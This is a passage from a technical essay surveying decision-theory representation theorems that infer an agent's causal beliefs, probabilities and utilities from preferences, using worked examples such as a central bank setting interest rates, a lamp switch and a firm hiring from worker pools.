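The third axiom is hard to satisfy. Suppose the minister thinks a raise has a 30 per cent chance of causing job losses, even given everything her language can express about the present. She will probably rank the raise strictly between bringing about X and bringing about Y, which the axiom forbids. She could satisfy it only with a richer language, in which some further statement, such as "employers can absorb the cost", determined what would happen. The options must also include do(X) for every atom and do(X or Y) for every pair. With ten primitive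 statements there are 1,024 atoms and 523,776 pairs, so the theorem lacks much of the advantage Blume, Easley and Halpern had gained by letting the agent rank only a few programs.

In return, the observer learns something about how she expects her actions to turn out, but only where the outcome matters to her. If she doesn't mind whether people lose their jobs, she is indifferent between do(X), do(Y) and do(X or Y), so the two atoms tie and the proof breaks the tie arbitrarily. The observer also can't learn her beliefs about the present. In the proof, a state is a pair of atoms, one for how things are and one for how they were before she acted. Utility can therefore depend on the starting atom, and again any positive probabilities for the starting atoms fit her choices.

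### Sequences of actions

Most plans have several steps. A person might walk to a café and then call a friend if it is open, or call first and then walk. *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) adds options of the form "do α, then β". Its states and outcomes are the same things, so the outcome of the first action can serve as the state in which the second begins.

However, an atom determines only whether a test is true now, not whether it will be true later, because the first action may change the answer. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore rewrite every plan in a standard form that specifies, for each atom, what to do first and which plan to follow afterwards. Their cancellation axiom compares lists of plans in this form. It is the only axiom they need besides the requirement that the agent's preferences be complete and transitive.

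The states must contain much more information. Each one includes a tree whose root is the atom that holds before the agent acts. Each point where she may act has a branch for every atom, and the branches are ranked by closeness. Two primitive statements give four atoms, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so there are 4 · 24 = 96 trees for one-step plans and 4 · 24⁵, or nearly 32 million, for two-step plans. The proof assigns equal probability to all trees of the same depth, then solves a set of linear equations for the utilities.

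As a result, a primitive statement such as "the café is open" has a probability of 1/2 for every agent, including someone who has just seen the owner lock the door. The representation uses utilities to account for the difference between agents.

The 2023 theorem allows the minister to be unsure what a raise would do, since trees with the same root can have different orders of closeness. But it also allows her to rank the raise above both "a raise with job losses" and "a raise without job losses". Cancellation treats these as three unrelated choices, and the utility of a final state can depend on which other states were close. Bjorndahl and Halpern believe they could restore restrictions like those in the earlier paper. They concede that cancellation is "not particularly intuitive" and are trying to break it into simpler axioms.

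### What a constructed state is

In the simplest case, the states come directly from the language. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (2025) points out that when a single agent's awareness is fixed, descriptions in terms of propositions and states are equivalent, by a theorem of Marshall Stone. An observer who has listed the tests has therefore also listed the atoms. He can leave out a relevant test as easily as Savage's observer can leave out a relevant state. But tests are closer to what he can observe, because they appear in the options the agent ranks, and he doesn't have to decide for her which descriptions mean the same thing.

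He also doesn't need to give two people the same states. Blume and colleagues imagine one trader who studies price-earnings ratios and another who studies the positions of the planets. Neither understands the other's tests, but both can rank buying and selling 100 shares of Google, so they can trade. Each has a representation with his or her own states, whereas Savage's framework would require them to share one list of states.

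Some constructed states have no description in the agent's language. In another example from Blume and colleagues, the outcomes are $50,000 and $0, and an agent without any tests ranks buying Google shares strictly between them. With a single state, the purchase would have to give one of the two outcomes for certain, so the representation needs at least two states, and two are enough. The observer may call them "Google is a good investment" and "Google is a bad investment", but the agent has no words for either. A second agent, who has a test for whether Google is a good investment, can have exactly the same representation, even though this agent can say what distinguishes the two states.

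Constructed states do not always come with probabilities either. *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (2024) also derives states from preferences among descriptions, but its two axioms characterise an agent who ranks each description by the worst way it could turn out. An observer could recover her states and how she ranks them from her preferences, but not which states she thinks more likely.

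## Halpern and Piermont: causal beliefs from preferences among interventions

The minister's preferences showed that she expected a higher minimum wage to reduce employment. Bjorndahl and Halpern represented this expectation as an order of closeness among atoms. That order determines each option's outcome but doesn't separate it into the effects of one variable on another. Economists and computer scientists usually describe such effects with equations. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making* (2024), Halpern and Piermont derive these equations, a probability, and a utility function from an agent's preferences.

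### A central bank's causal model

Their example is a simplified Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, which has to set an interest rate. There are five variables, and each is either high (1) or low (0). The growth of the economy and the prior interest rate are exogenous, which means that their values come from outside the model. The current rate, inflation and employment are endogenous, and three equations determine them:

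- rate = prior rate
- inflation = 1 − rate
- employment = 1 − rate · (1 − growth)

The rate stays where it was unless the bank changes it. A high rate keeps inflation low, but it also lowers employment if growth is low.

The variables and equations make up a causal model. Halpern, in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* (2000), traces the use of such equations to Sewall Wright's work in the 1920s. Halpern and Piermont use Judea Pearl's version. Which variables are exogenous depends on who is deciding. The interest rate is endogenous for the bank, but a firm deciding whether to borrow can treat it as exogenous.

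A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable, so the bank has four possible contexts. An atom assigns a value to all five variables, so there are 2⁵ = 32 atoms. In each context, the equations determine one atom. For example, if growth is high and the prior rate is low, then the rate is low and both inflation and employment are high.

An intervention, written do[Y ← y], replaces the equation for Y with Y = y and leaves the other equations unchanged. After do[rate ← 1], the rate is high, and inflation falls because its equation still holds. But do[inflation ← 0] does not raise the rate, because inflation doesn't appear in the equation for the rate. So although "inflation = 1 − rate" and "rate = 1 − inflation" are equivalent in ordinary algebra, they imply different effects of interventions in a causal model.

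Halpern and Piermont consider only recursive models, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on exogenous variables and earlier endogenous ones. Here, the rate comes first in that order. A recursive model has exactly one solution in every context, before and after any intervention. Without this restriction, there may be several solutions or none. For example, if X = Y and Y = X, both variables could be 0 or both could be 1. The restriction excludes feedback, such as that between supply and demand or, in another of Halpern's examples, between populations of rabbits and wolves.

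### The value of a policy

The bank's utility is 2 · employment − inflation. Suppose it knows the prior rate and gives high growth a probability of q.

| Policy | Utility if growth is high | Utility if growth is low | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| do[rate ← 1] | 2 | 0 | 2q |
| do[rate ← 0] | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| if growth is high then do[rate ← 1] else do[rate ← 0] | 2 | 1 | 1 + q |

When growth is high, a high rate keeps inflation down without reducing employment. When growth is low, a high rate reduces employment, which the bank cares about most. If the bank can choose only between the first two policies, it should choose a high rate if q is above 1/2. It prefers the conditional policy to either of them, as long as q is neither 0 nor 1.

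The options in this theorem are conditional interventions of this kind, built with "if … then … else" like the programs in Blume, Easley and Halpern's theorem. An intervention can set several variables at once, or none, which is written do[ ]. The bank can intervene only on endogenous variables, but its tests can also involve exogenous ones, so it can make its policy depend on growth even though it cannot control growth.

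To find the result of a policy in some context, first solve the equations to get the atom that holds before the bank acts. The policy assigns an intervention to that atom. Then change the equations as the intervention requires and solve them again. Halpern and Piermont's representation consists of a causal model M, a probability p on contexts and a utility function u on atoms, such that the agent ranks policies by

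EU(A) = Σ p(c) · u(A(c)), summed over all contexts c,

where A(c) is the atom that results from policy A in context c. Contexts play the part of Savage's states and atoms the part of his outcomes. Unlike Savage's outcomes, though, an atom includes a description of the state in which it occurs, since it assigns values to the exogenous variables too.

### How indifference reveals an expected effect

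The theorem goes in the other direction, from the ranking of policies to the model. An observer who doesn't know the bank's equations can discover what the bank expects an intervention to do by offering to add a second intervention.

Suppose the prior rate is low, growth is low, and the bank is thinking of raising the rate. The observer offers to set employment as well, by some means outside the model.

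| Intervention | Inflation | Employment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| do[rate ← 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do[rate ← 1, employment ← 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| do[rate ← 1, employment ← 1] | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The bank is indifferent between the first two and prefers the third. Forcing employment down as well as raising the rate makes no difference to the bank, so it must expect employment to be low anyway if it raises the rate. This inference relies on what Halpern calls composition, the principle that setting a variable to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else.

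The observer needs to know the bank's preferences in this particular situation, so he makes each option conditional on an atom a. Z = z is called compatible with do[Y ← y], given a, if the agent is indifferent between "if a then do[Y ← y]" and "if a then do[Y ← y, Z ← z]". Both policies do nothing if a is false. In the example, low employment is compatible with raising the rate, but high employment is not.

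A value can be compatible with an action even if the agent doesn't expect the action to produce it. If the bank didn't care about employment, both values would be compatible with raising the rate, and the observer would learn nothing about which effect the bank expected. Halpern and Piermont point this out and reply that it doesn't affect whether a representation exists, because the model can treat the two results alike. But it does affect one of their axioms.

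### The axioms

The agent's preference relation is a weak order on all conditional interventions. An atom is null if she is indifferent between all policies given that atom. Halpern and Piermont assume the following:

1. Cancellation (A1), with interventions as the primitive choices.
2. Model uniqueness (A2). In each context, at most one atom is non-null.
3. Definiteness (A3). Given any atom, and after any intervention, every endogenous variable that the intervention does not set has at least one compatible value.
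4. Centeredness (A4). Given an atom, if an intervention sets some variables to the values they already have, then the present value of every other endogenous variable is compatible with it.
5. Recursivity (A5). The relation "is affected by", defined below, contains no cycles.

A2 excludes uncertainty about the equations. If growth is high and the prior rate is low, the bank's model implies high inflation. The bank should therefore not care what a policy would do if inflation were low under those same conditions. If it did care, it would be treating a second solution as possible in the same context.

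Like Bjorndahl and Halpern's third axiom, A3 excludes uncertainty about the effects of an intervention. The bank might be unsure whether raising the rate would reduce employment, even given a complete description of the present. It would then rank the raise strictly between "raise the rate and force employment down" and "raise the rate and keep employment up", so neither value of employment would be compatible.

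A bank might violate A4 if it believed that announcements themselves can affect markets. If the rate is already low and the bank thinks that formally setting it to "low" would calm the markets, then doing so differs from doing nothing.

Axiom A5 is meant to ensure that the equations are recursive. Given an atom, X is unaffected by Y if setting Y never changes which values of X are compatible, whatever other variables the agent has set. Otherwise X is affected by Y. A5 combines the "affected by" relations from all atoms and requires that no chain of them leads from a variable back to itself.

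Apart from cancellation, Halpern and Piermont's axioms are quite different from Bjorndahl and Halpern's. They come from axioms that David Galles, Pearl and Halpern gave for causal models, whereas the earlier axioms came from David Lewis's work on counterfactuals. Halpern and Piermont also need fewer interventions. With 32 atoms, Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem needs at least 528, one for each atom and each pair of atoms. Halpern and Piermont's bank has 27, because it can set each of its three endogenous variables high, set it low or leave it alone. But it still has to rank all of the roughly 6 · 10⁴⁵ ways of assigning one of these interventions to each of the 32 atoms.

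### The two theorems

According to Theorem 1, a preference relation has a representation of this kind if and only if it satisfies A1 to A5. Halpern and Piermont call an agent with such preferences causally sophisticated and propose the axioms as a test of whether someone's choices are consistent with any causal model.

For uniqueness, they strengthen the third axiom:

Strong Definiteness (A3*) requires that, for any non-null atom and any intervention, every endogenous variable the intervention does not set has exactly one compatible value.

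If the agent also satisfies A3*, the model is unique in every non-null context. A representation is called identifiable if all representations of the same preferences agree, in non-null contexts, about what would be true after every intervention. According to Theorem 2, a representation is identifiable if and only if the agent satisfies A3*.

### The central bank fails the test

Each theorem is an "if and only if" statement, and a short calculation shows that one direction of each fails for the bank in Halpern and Piermont's example. Suppose the prior rate is low and growth is high.

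| Intervention | Rate | Inflation | Employment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do[ ] | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do[rate ← 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| do[inflation ← 0] | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| do[inflation ← 0, rate ← 1] | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A high rate is not compatible with doing nothing, since raising the rate increases the bank's utility from 1 to 2. Once inflation is set to 0, raising the rate does not change the bank's utility, so a high rate is compatible with that intervention. Inflation therefore affects the rate under the definition.

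The rate also affects inflation. Low inflation is compatible with raising the rate but not with doing nothing. The two relations form a cycle, so the bank violates A5. Yet its preferences have a representation, because they were calculated from a recursive causal model, a probability and a utility function. A3* fails too, since both rates are compatible with do[inflation ← 0].

The problem arises because the bank cares about the rate only as a means of controlling inflation. Once something else has controlled inflation, the bank is indifferent to the rate, and this indifference wrongly counts as an effect under the definition of "affected by". In Halpern's earlier definition, one variable affects another only if changing the first changes the value of the second, so the bank's model has no cycle. Halpern and Piermont used the agent's indifference instead of the variables' values because indifference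 is what an observer can find in her preferences.

Someone who tested the bank's choices against the axioms would therefore conclude that no causal model fits them. This gap is serious because people value many of the things they control only for their effects. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, uses the same definition, and *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) cites the theorem without correcting it.

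The printed proof covers only the other direction, from the axioms to a representation, which is unaffected. Assuming A3* also closes the gap. If every variable has exactly one compatible value after each intervention, that value must be the one the equations give. "Affected by" then has its earlier meaning, and a recursive model can't produce a cycle. For example, suppose the bank slightly dislikes high rates in themselves, so its utility is 2 · employment − inflation − 0.1 · rate. Its utility in the last row of the table then falls to 1.9, which breaks the tie, and this bank satisfies all the axioms, including A3*.

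Theorem 2 has a similar gap, because A3* is sufficient for a unique model but not necessary. The original bank violates A3*, but its equations are identifiable if it gives both high and low growth some probability. The bank is never indifferent between two values of inflation, or of employment, so its preferences determine both after every intervention. We can then infer that the rate influences inflation and, when growth is low, employment. In a recursive model, neither can then influence the rate, so the rate keeps its prior value unless the bank sets it. Every representation therefore contains the same equations in the contexts the bank thinks possible. The printed proof of necessity assumes that two models differ and shows that A3* fails, which only proves sufficiency again.

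### From preferences to equations

We can follow the proof with the bank that dislikes high rates. It has three stages.

The first stage constructs an order of closeness among atoms. It uses a list of the variables with the exogenous ones first and each variable after those that affect it: growth, prior rate, rate, inflation, employment. Whichever of two atoms agrees with a third, a, for longer down the list is closer to a. If both first differ from a at the same variable, the comparison is decided at the first variable on which they differ from each other. The closer atom is the one whose value for that variable is compatible, given a, with setting the earlier endogenous variables to the values the two atoms share. A fixed rule breaks any remaining ties.

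Let a be the atom with low growth, a low prior rate, a low rate, high inflation and high employment, and consider raising the rate. Four atoms have the same context as a and a high rate.

| Rate | Inflation | Employment | Closeness to a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | first |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | second |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | third or fourth |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | third or fourth |

All four atoms differ from *a* in the interest rate, so we compare them on the next variable, inflation. Low inflation is compatible with raising the rate, so the first two atoms are closer to *a* than the others. Of those two, the first is closer because low employment is compatible with a high rate and low inflation. The bank's equations also predict this atom.

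Halpern and Piermont then show that, given a, the bank is indifferent between raising the rate and setting every endogenous variable to its value in the closest atom. They add the variables one at a time in the order of the list. Once the bank has raised the rate, it is indifferent to also forcing inflation down, and then to forcing employment down as well. This step uses A5, which ensures that setting variables later in the list doesn't disturb the earlier ones.

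This indifference is the only fact about closeness that Bjorndahl and Halpern's proof needs, so the second stage applies their theorem. The result is a closest-world model with a probability and a utility function, in which an intervention moves the agent to the closest atom where that intervention has been carried out.

The third stage turns the closest-world model into a causal model. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) showed that recursive causal models and a suitably restricted class of closest-world models agree on which statements about interventions are always true. The observer finds the equation for a variable by setting all the earlier endogenous variables and reading the variable's value in the closest atom. In every context the bank thinks possible, inflation is 1 after do[rate ← 0] and 0 after do[rate ← 1], so the equation is inflation = 1 − rate. In the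 other contexts, the observer can choose any equation.

A2 implies that each possible context contains just one non-null atom. That atom's probability therefore becomes the context's probability, and the utility function needs to cover only the atoms that the agent could reach from it.

### Equations that preferences can't distinguish

Without A3*, more than one model may fit. Suppose someone is standing in a dark room beside a switch X, which is off (0). The lamp Y can be off (0), dim (1) or bright (2). She wants light but doesn't mind whether it is dim or bright, and she slightly dislikes having the switch on, because of the electricity it uses. She may believe either of two equations:

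- Y = X, so the switch turns on a dim light
- Y = 2X, so the switch turns on a bright light

Suppose light has a utility of 1 and the electricity lowers her utility by 0.1. With either equation, turning on the switch has a utility of 0.9 and leaving it off has a utility of 0. Setting the lamp directly overrides the equation. Every policy therefore has the same value under both models. Given that the switch is off, "dim" and "bright" are both compatible with turning it on, so she violates A3* but satisfies the other axioms.

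The observer can predict everything she will do in this room, but he can't learn from her how bright the lamp is. As in Bjorndahl and Halpern's theorem, an agent's preferences reveal which effects she expects only when she cares about the difference between them.

Halpern and Piermont's smaller example doesn't quite illustrate the problem. It has one exogenous variable U, one endogenous variable X, and the rival equations X = U and X = 2U. The agent is certain that U = 0 and is indifferent between X = 1 and X = 2, both of which she prefers to X = 0. Both equations then give X = 0, and any intervention on X overrides both. They differ only if U = 1, which she gives a probability of zero, and the definition of identifiability excludes such contexts. Her preferences even satisfy A3*. In the lamp example, the equations predict different results for something she could do.

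### The probability is not unique

The probability isn't unique, and neither theorem claims that it is. Atoms include the context, so the agent's utility can depend on the context, which no intervention can change. The rescaling argument from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem therefore applies, with a separate factor for each context.

Suppose the bank gives high growth a probability of 0.6 and has its original utility function. Now suppose instead that it gives high growth a probability of 0.2, and that every utility is three times as large when growth is high and half as large when growth is low.

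| Policy | q = 0.6, original utilities | q = 0.2, rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|
| do[rate ← 1] | 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0 = 1.2 | 0.2 · 6 + 0.8 · 0 = 1.2 |
| do[rate ← 0] | 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 1 = 1 | 0.2 · 3 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1 |
| high rate if growth is high, low rate otherwise | 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6 | 0.2 · 6 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 1.6 |

The expected utility of every other policy also stays the same, and any q strictly between 0 and 1 would fit with suitable utilities.

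Rescaling does not change the equations. The observer infers them from the agent's indifference between two interventions in the same context, and rescaling multiplies the value of both by the same factor, so the agent remains indifferent. Savage's theorem, by contrast, gives a unique probability but takes the results of each act as given. In Halpern and Piermont's framework, an observer can sometimes learn exactly what the bank thinks a higher rate would do, while learning nothing about how likely it thinks high growth is, except that the bank hasn't ruled it out.

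Halpern and colleagues describe the 2024 theorem as showing that an agent's utility function and current beliefs "can be elicited from behavioral data". An observer can elicit her beliefs about the equations from such data if A3* holds, but needs further information or assumptions to elicit her probabilities or utilities.

The obvious extra assumption is that utility depends only on inflation and employment, as it does in the example. This rules out the rescaling, but the observer still can't always find q, because there are only finitely many policies. Suppose he even knows that the bank's utility is exactly 2 · employment − inflation. By setting inflation and employment directly, the bank can obtain a utility of −1, 0, 1 or 2, whether growth is high or low. When one policy is better if growth is high and another is better if growth is low, the bank's choice between them depends on whether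 q/(1 − q) is above or below a ratio of two whole numbers, each from 1 to 3. No such ratio lies strictly between 2 and 3, so the bank ranks its policies the same way for every q between 2/3 and 3/4. To narrow this range, the observer would have to add coin tosses to the exogenous variables, much as Savage added them to the states.

### Interventions that nobody can make

The observer also needs the bank's preferences about interventions it can't carry out. For example, no central bank can set inflation directly while leaving the interest rate alone. Yet the bank has to rank policies that contain do[inflation ← 0], which represents an outside action whose cause the model doesn't describe. The bank must also rank policies that depend on tests it may be unable to perform, such as a test of whether growth is high.

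These interventions matter because ordinary choices can be consistent with several causal beliefs. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe, the Aitions, who have always prayed before dawn and believe that the sun will not rise unless they do. In the Aitions' model, praying has a utility of 9 and not praying has a utility of 0, so they pray, and the sun rises as they expect. The correct model also predicts a sunrise after every prayer, so the Aitions never see anything that would change their minds.

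Watching them hardly helps a visitor, because someone who knows that the sun rises regardless but enjoys praying would get up just as early. To tell the two apart by Halpern and Piermont's method, the visitor would need to know how each ranks two options, "don't pray" and "don't pray, and stop the sun from rising". The believer is indifferent between them, while the person who only enjoys praying prefers the first. Nobody can offer the second option, so the visitor would have to ask them which they prefer, as with Savage's constant acts and Mr Smith's imaginary lotteries.

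The problem is smaller where the agent can intervene on most of the variables. An engineer who can open any valve and set any pump in a plant could face many of the choices that the theorem requires. Even then, the observer has to find exact indifference, and a choice between two options doesn't show whether the person is indifferent or slightly prefers the one she picked.

### Uncertainty about the equations

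The bank in the theorem is certain of its equations. If it learned the context, it would know exactly what every intervention would do. Real central bankers disagree about such things and are often unsure. Halpern and Piermont reply that uncertainty about the equations can always become uncertainty about the context, if the modeller is free to add exogenous variables. Suppose the bank isn't sure whether the interest rate affects inflation at all. Add an exogenous variable S that acts as a switch, and change the equation to

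inflation = 1 − rate · S.

If S = 1, a high rate lowers inflation as before. If S = 0, inflation is high whatever the rate. The bank is certain of this larger model but uncertain about S, and its probability that S = 1 is its degree of belief that the rate has an effect.

This works formally, but it moves the belief into the part of the representation that preferences don't determine. Suppose the bank is 80 per cent confident that the rate affects inflation. Its preferences fit a confidence of 50 per cent just as well if its utilities are rescaled. The observer can learn that the bank considers both hypotheses possible, and what it thinks would follow from each, but not which it considers more likely. He also has to ask the bank to rank policies such as "raise the rate if interest rates affect inflation", although the bank may be unable to find out whether they do.

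Halpern and Piermont accept that the switch may be unsuitable where the set of variables is fixed in advance. They conjecture that their axioms without A2 would allow for uncertainty about the model, though the theorem would need a different proof. Dropping only A2 seems unlikely to be enough. Suppose growth is high, the prior rate is low, and the bank thinks it equally likely that raising the rate would or would not reduce inflation. If S isn't among the variables, raising the rate has an expected utility of 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5. Raising the rate and setting inflation gives 2 if inflation is set low and 1 if it is set high. Neither value of inflation is compatible with raising the rate, so the bank violates A3 as well.

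*Unintended Consequences* instead gives the agent a probability over causal models from the start. In each period she chooses an intervention and some variables to observe, and nature draws a new context from a distribution she already knows. She then updates her beliefs about the model. If she sees something inconsistent with every model she considered possible, she turns to other models. Halpern and colleagues illustrate this with a governor in colonial India who pays a bounty for dead cobras and finds that people have started to breed them. This agent can be unsure what causes what, but the paper assumes her probabilities rather than deriving them from her preferences.

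### Several steps and several agents

The theorem covers only a single intervention, which may be conditional. Plans often have several steps, and the two ways of representing causal beliefs may then give different results. In a causal model, setting the rate and then employment has the same result as setting employment and then the rate, because both orders replace the same two equations. In a closest-world model the order can matter, because the first action moves the agent to a new world, and which worlds are close depends on the world she is in. The world she reaches by making two changes one after the other may be unrelated to the closest world in which both have been made.

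The order of a plan's steps can matter even in a causal model if a step is conditional. A bank with the step "if inflation is high, raise the rate" may raise the rate if that step comes first, but never if it has just set inflation to 0. Bjorndahl and Halpern needed far larger states to extend their closest-world theorem to plans with several steps. Halpern and Piermont leave the corresponding theorem for causal models open.

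They also leave open the case of several agents. When the bank announces a higher rate, firms get evidence about the economy, and what they then believe may affect how much they hire. To predict the effect on employment, the bank would need beliefs about the firms' causal models as well as its own.

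## Other ways to infer causal beliefs from choice: Schenone, and Ellis and Thysen

Two other theorems describe causal beliefs with arrows and probabilities instead of Halpern and Piermont's equations, so the agent can be unsure how strongly one variable affects another. Pablo Schenone infers these beliefs from how the agent would bet after an intervention, while Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen use only how often the agent chooses each action.

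### Directed acyclic graphs

A directed acyclic graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows into it. A graph fits a probability distribution if the probability of any combination of values equals the product of the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values.

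Schenone's example concerns the ability A, education E and lifetime earnings L of a Mr Kane. If arrows run from ability to the other two, then

P(A, E, L) = P(A) · P(E | A) · P(L | A).

The graph has no arrow between education and earnings, which implies that they are independent given ability. Someone who knows Mr Kane's ability learns nothing about his earnings from his education. But the chain E → A → L implies the same independence and fits the same distributions. Read causally, the chain means that education raises earnings through ability, while the first graph means that education has no effect on them. So a graph that only summarises a distribution doesn't show what causes what.

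When two arrows instead point into the same variable, the two causes can be independent but become dependent once we know their common effect. Suppose talent and family money are independent, each with probability 1/2, and that someone gets into college with probability 0.9 if he has at least one of them and 0.1 if he has neither. Among college students, a rich one is talented with probability 0.5 and a poor one with probability 0.9.

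### Schenone: bets after an intervention

In Schenone's *Causality* (2017), the agent, an econometrician called Alex, decides in two stages. Alex first chooses a policy, which sets some variables and leaves the others to chance, and then a Savage act, which pays money depending on how those others turn out. Alex has preferences over pairs of a policy and an act, which include how Alex would bet on Mr Kane's earnings after forcing him to get a degree. Alex may bet differently after seeing him get one.

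For example, suppose Alex thinks Mr Kane is able with probability 0.5, and that he will get a degree with probability 0.8 if he is able and 0.2 if he isn't. With a degree, his probability of high earnings is 0.8 if he is able and 0.4 if he isn't. Without one, it is 0.6 if he is able and 0.2 if he isn't.

| | Probability of high earnings if Alex observes it | If Alex forces it |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.72 | 0.60 |
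| No degree | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Mr Kane's degree is evidence of his ability if he chose to get it, but not if Alex forced it on him, so the second column shows only the effect of education.

Schenone's definition of a cause uses the second kind of bet. For Alex, education causes earnings if forcing education to some value changes how Alex bets on earnings while interventions hold every other variable fixed. Holding the others fixed excludes indirect effects. If Alex believes A → E → L, changing ability alters Alex's bets on earnings only when education isn't held fixed, so ability doesn't count as a cause of earnings.

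Schenone assumes that after every policy Alex maximises expected utility, with the same utility function for money, and gives every combination of values a positive probability. The list of variables must also include anything that might influence two of the others, although Alex can add a placeholder for an unknown influence. There are three axioms:

1. In any set of variables, at least one has no cause within the set. This rules out cycles.
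2. However many causes of a variable Alex has observed or set, the remaining ones still provide information about it.
3. If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once Alex knows the causes of both.

According to Schenone's first theorem, Alex's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some directed acyclic graph represents those preferences. This requires that, after any policy, the graph left after deleting the variables Alex set and their arrows fits Alex's beliefs about the remaining variables. The graph is unique, and it has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the first causes the second in Schenone's sense.

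The third axiom as printed in the 2020 version is too strong. It requires the independence to hold even if Alex also knows the values of any other variables, including a common effect of the two. A graph can represent the beliefs of someone who thinks that talent and money both help people get into college, but she would violate the axiom because talent and money are dependent among college students. Allowing only other variables that neither of the two affects seems to repair the theorem, and the proof uses only those.

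A fourth axiom links interventions to ordinary evidence. Once Alex knows the values of all the causes of a variable, it must make no difference whether Alex observed those values or set them. Alex could satisfy the first three axioms and violate this one by believing that employers pay less to anyone who has taken part in an experiment. With the fourth axiom, the observer can calculate Alex's beliefs after any intervention from Alex's ordinary beliefs and the graph. In the example,

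P(high earnings | do(degree)) = 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4 = 0.6.

Like Savage's theorem, this one assumes that money has the same utility in every state, but here the observer can sometimes notice when it doesn't. Suppose Mr Kane himself is betting, and ability plays no role. He thinks his probability of getting a degree is 0.5, and his probability of high earnings is 0.8 with a degree and 0.2 without. A dollar is worth half as much to him if he earns a lot. A $1 bet on getting a degree is then worth 0.5 · (0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 1) = 0.3 to him, and a $1 bet against it is worth 0.45, so the observer infers that he gives a degree a probability of 0.4. But if someone guarantees him high earnings, both bets are worth 0.25, and the observer infers 0.5. Since fixing his earnings changes his bets on his education, his earnings count as a cause of his education as well as an effect of it, which violates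 the first axiom.

If the value of money depended only on education, the observer would get no such warning. Suppose a dollar would be worth twice as much to Mr Kane if he had a degree, because of his student debts. The observer would then infer from his bets that he gives the degree a probability of 2/3, whether or not anyone fixed his earnings. The observer would correctly recover the arrow from education to earnings but get the probability of the degree wrong.

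Schenone presents the axioms as norms for an econometric model, which a researcher can easily query about hypothetical policies. A person, by contrast, would have to tell the observer how she would bet on Mr Kane's earnings if somebody had fixed his ability at some level.

### Ellis and Thysen: frequencies of choice

Ellis and Thysen (2021), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, don't need answers to such questions. Their agent has a graph, which may be wrong. She estimates the strength of each arrow from records of her own past choices and their results, and uses the estimates to predict the outcome of each action. She then chooses actions at random, favouring those with higher predicted expected utility U:

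frequency of a = exp(U(a)) / Σ exp(U(b)), summed over all available actions b.

In their hiring example, a firm recruits from several pools of workers and learns each worker's ability, education and productivity only after hiring him. It may hold either of two theories:

- Human capital: pool → education → productivity.
- Signalling: pool → ability → productivity, with another arrow from ability to education.

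A university has reason to find out which theory the firm holds. Relaxing admission standards may reduce what the firm will pay for a degree if it treats the degree as a sign of ability, but won't if it thinks that education makes people productive.

A firm with the human capital theory predicts the share of productive workers in a pool as

Σ P(e | pool) · P(productive | e), summed over levels of education e,

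where the second factor comes from all its past hires taken together. With the signalling theory, ability takes the place of education. The university can tell the two apart by finding pools in which one of these variables is unrelated to everything else.

Suppose half of the workers in each of two pools are educated, and education is unrelated to both ability and productivity. In the first pool 80 per cent are able, and in the second 20 per cent. Able workers are productive with probability 0.9 and other workers with probability 0.1. The human capital firm finds that its educated hires are no more productive than the rest, and both pools have the same share of educated workers, so it hires equally from each. The signalling firm predicts that 74 per cent of the first pool and 26 per cent of the second will be productive. If a productive worker has a utility of 2 and an unproductive one 0,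 the expected utilities differ by 0.96, and the firm hires from the first pool 72 per cent of the time. If education and ability swap roles, the human capital firm hires from the first pool 72 per cent of the time and the signalling firm hires equally from each.

| The firm's theory | Share hired from the first pool if education is unrelated to the rest | If ability is unrelated to the rest |
|---|---|---|
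| Education alone leads to productivity | 50% | 72% |
| Ability alone leads to productivity | 72% | 50% |
| Both, one after the other in a chain | 50% | 50% |
| Both, by separate routes | 72% | 72% |

In the chain, making either variable unrelated to the rest breaks the only route from hiring to productivity, so the university needs another pair of pools to find the chain's order. Suppose that half of each pool is productive, regardless of education, and that a worker is able if he is educated, productive or both. In the first pool 80 per cent are educated, and in the second 20 per cent. A firm that believes ability → education → productivity sees no link between education and productivity, so it hires equally from both. A firm that believes education → ability → productivity sees that educated workers are more often able and that able workers are more often productive. It therefore predicts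 one and a half times as many productive workers from the first pool as from the second, although the pools are equally productive.

Ellis and Thysen prove that choices determine every minimal chain from action to outcome, meaning every chain that the agent couldn't shorten by leaving out a variable. Two agents behave identically if and only if they have the same minimal chains and their utility functions differ at most by a constant. Other arrows may not affect choices. For example, a human capital firm might hire the same way whether or not it thinks education also improves ability. The result covers only graphs in which any two parents of the same variable are joined by an arrow, so it doesn't apply to the example of talent, money and college.

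The observer must also know the records from which the agent learns, because the same theory can lead to very different behaviour. In another of their examples, a doctor believes that treatment affects Alzheimer's disease only by changing the build-up of plaque in the brain. A drug always prevents the disease but leaves plaque. Without the drug, half of the patients have plaque and get the disease. The other half have no plaque, and three quarters of them stay healthy. If the doctor usually prescribes the drug, most of her patients with plaque are healthy, so plaque looks harmless. If she rarely prescribes it, most of her patients with plaque are ill, so she avoids a drug that leaves plaque. With a utility of 30 for health and 0 for disease, she could settle into withholding the drug from about 3 per cent of patients, from 34 per cent, or from nearly all of them. An observer who saw only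 that one doctor almost always prescribed the drug and another almost never did might conclude that they had different theories, even if they had the same one.

### What each theorem needs and recovers

| Theorem | What the observer needs | What he recovers | What he may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
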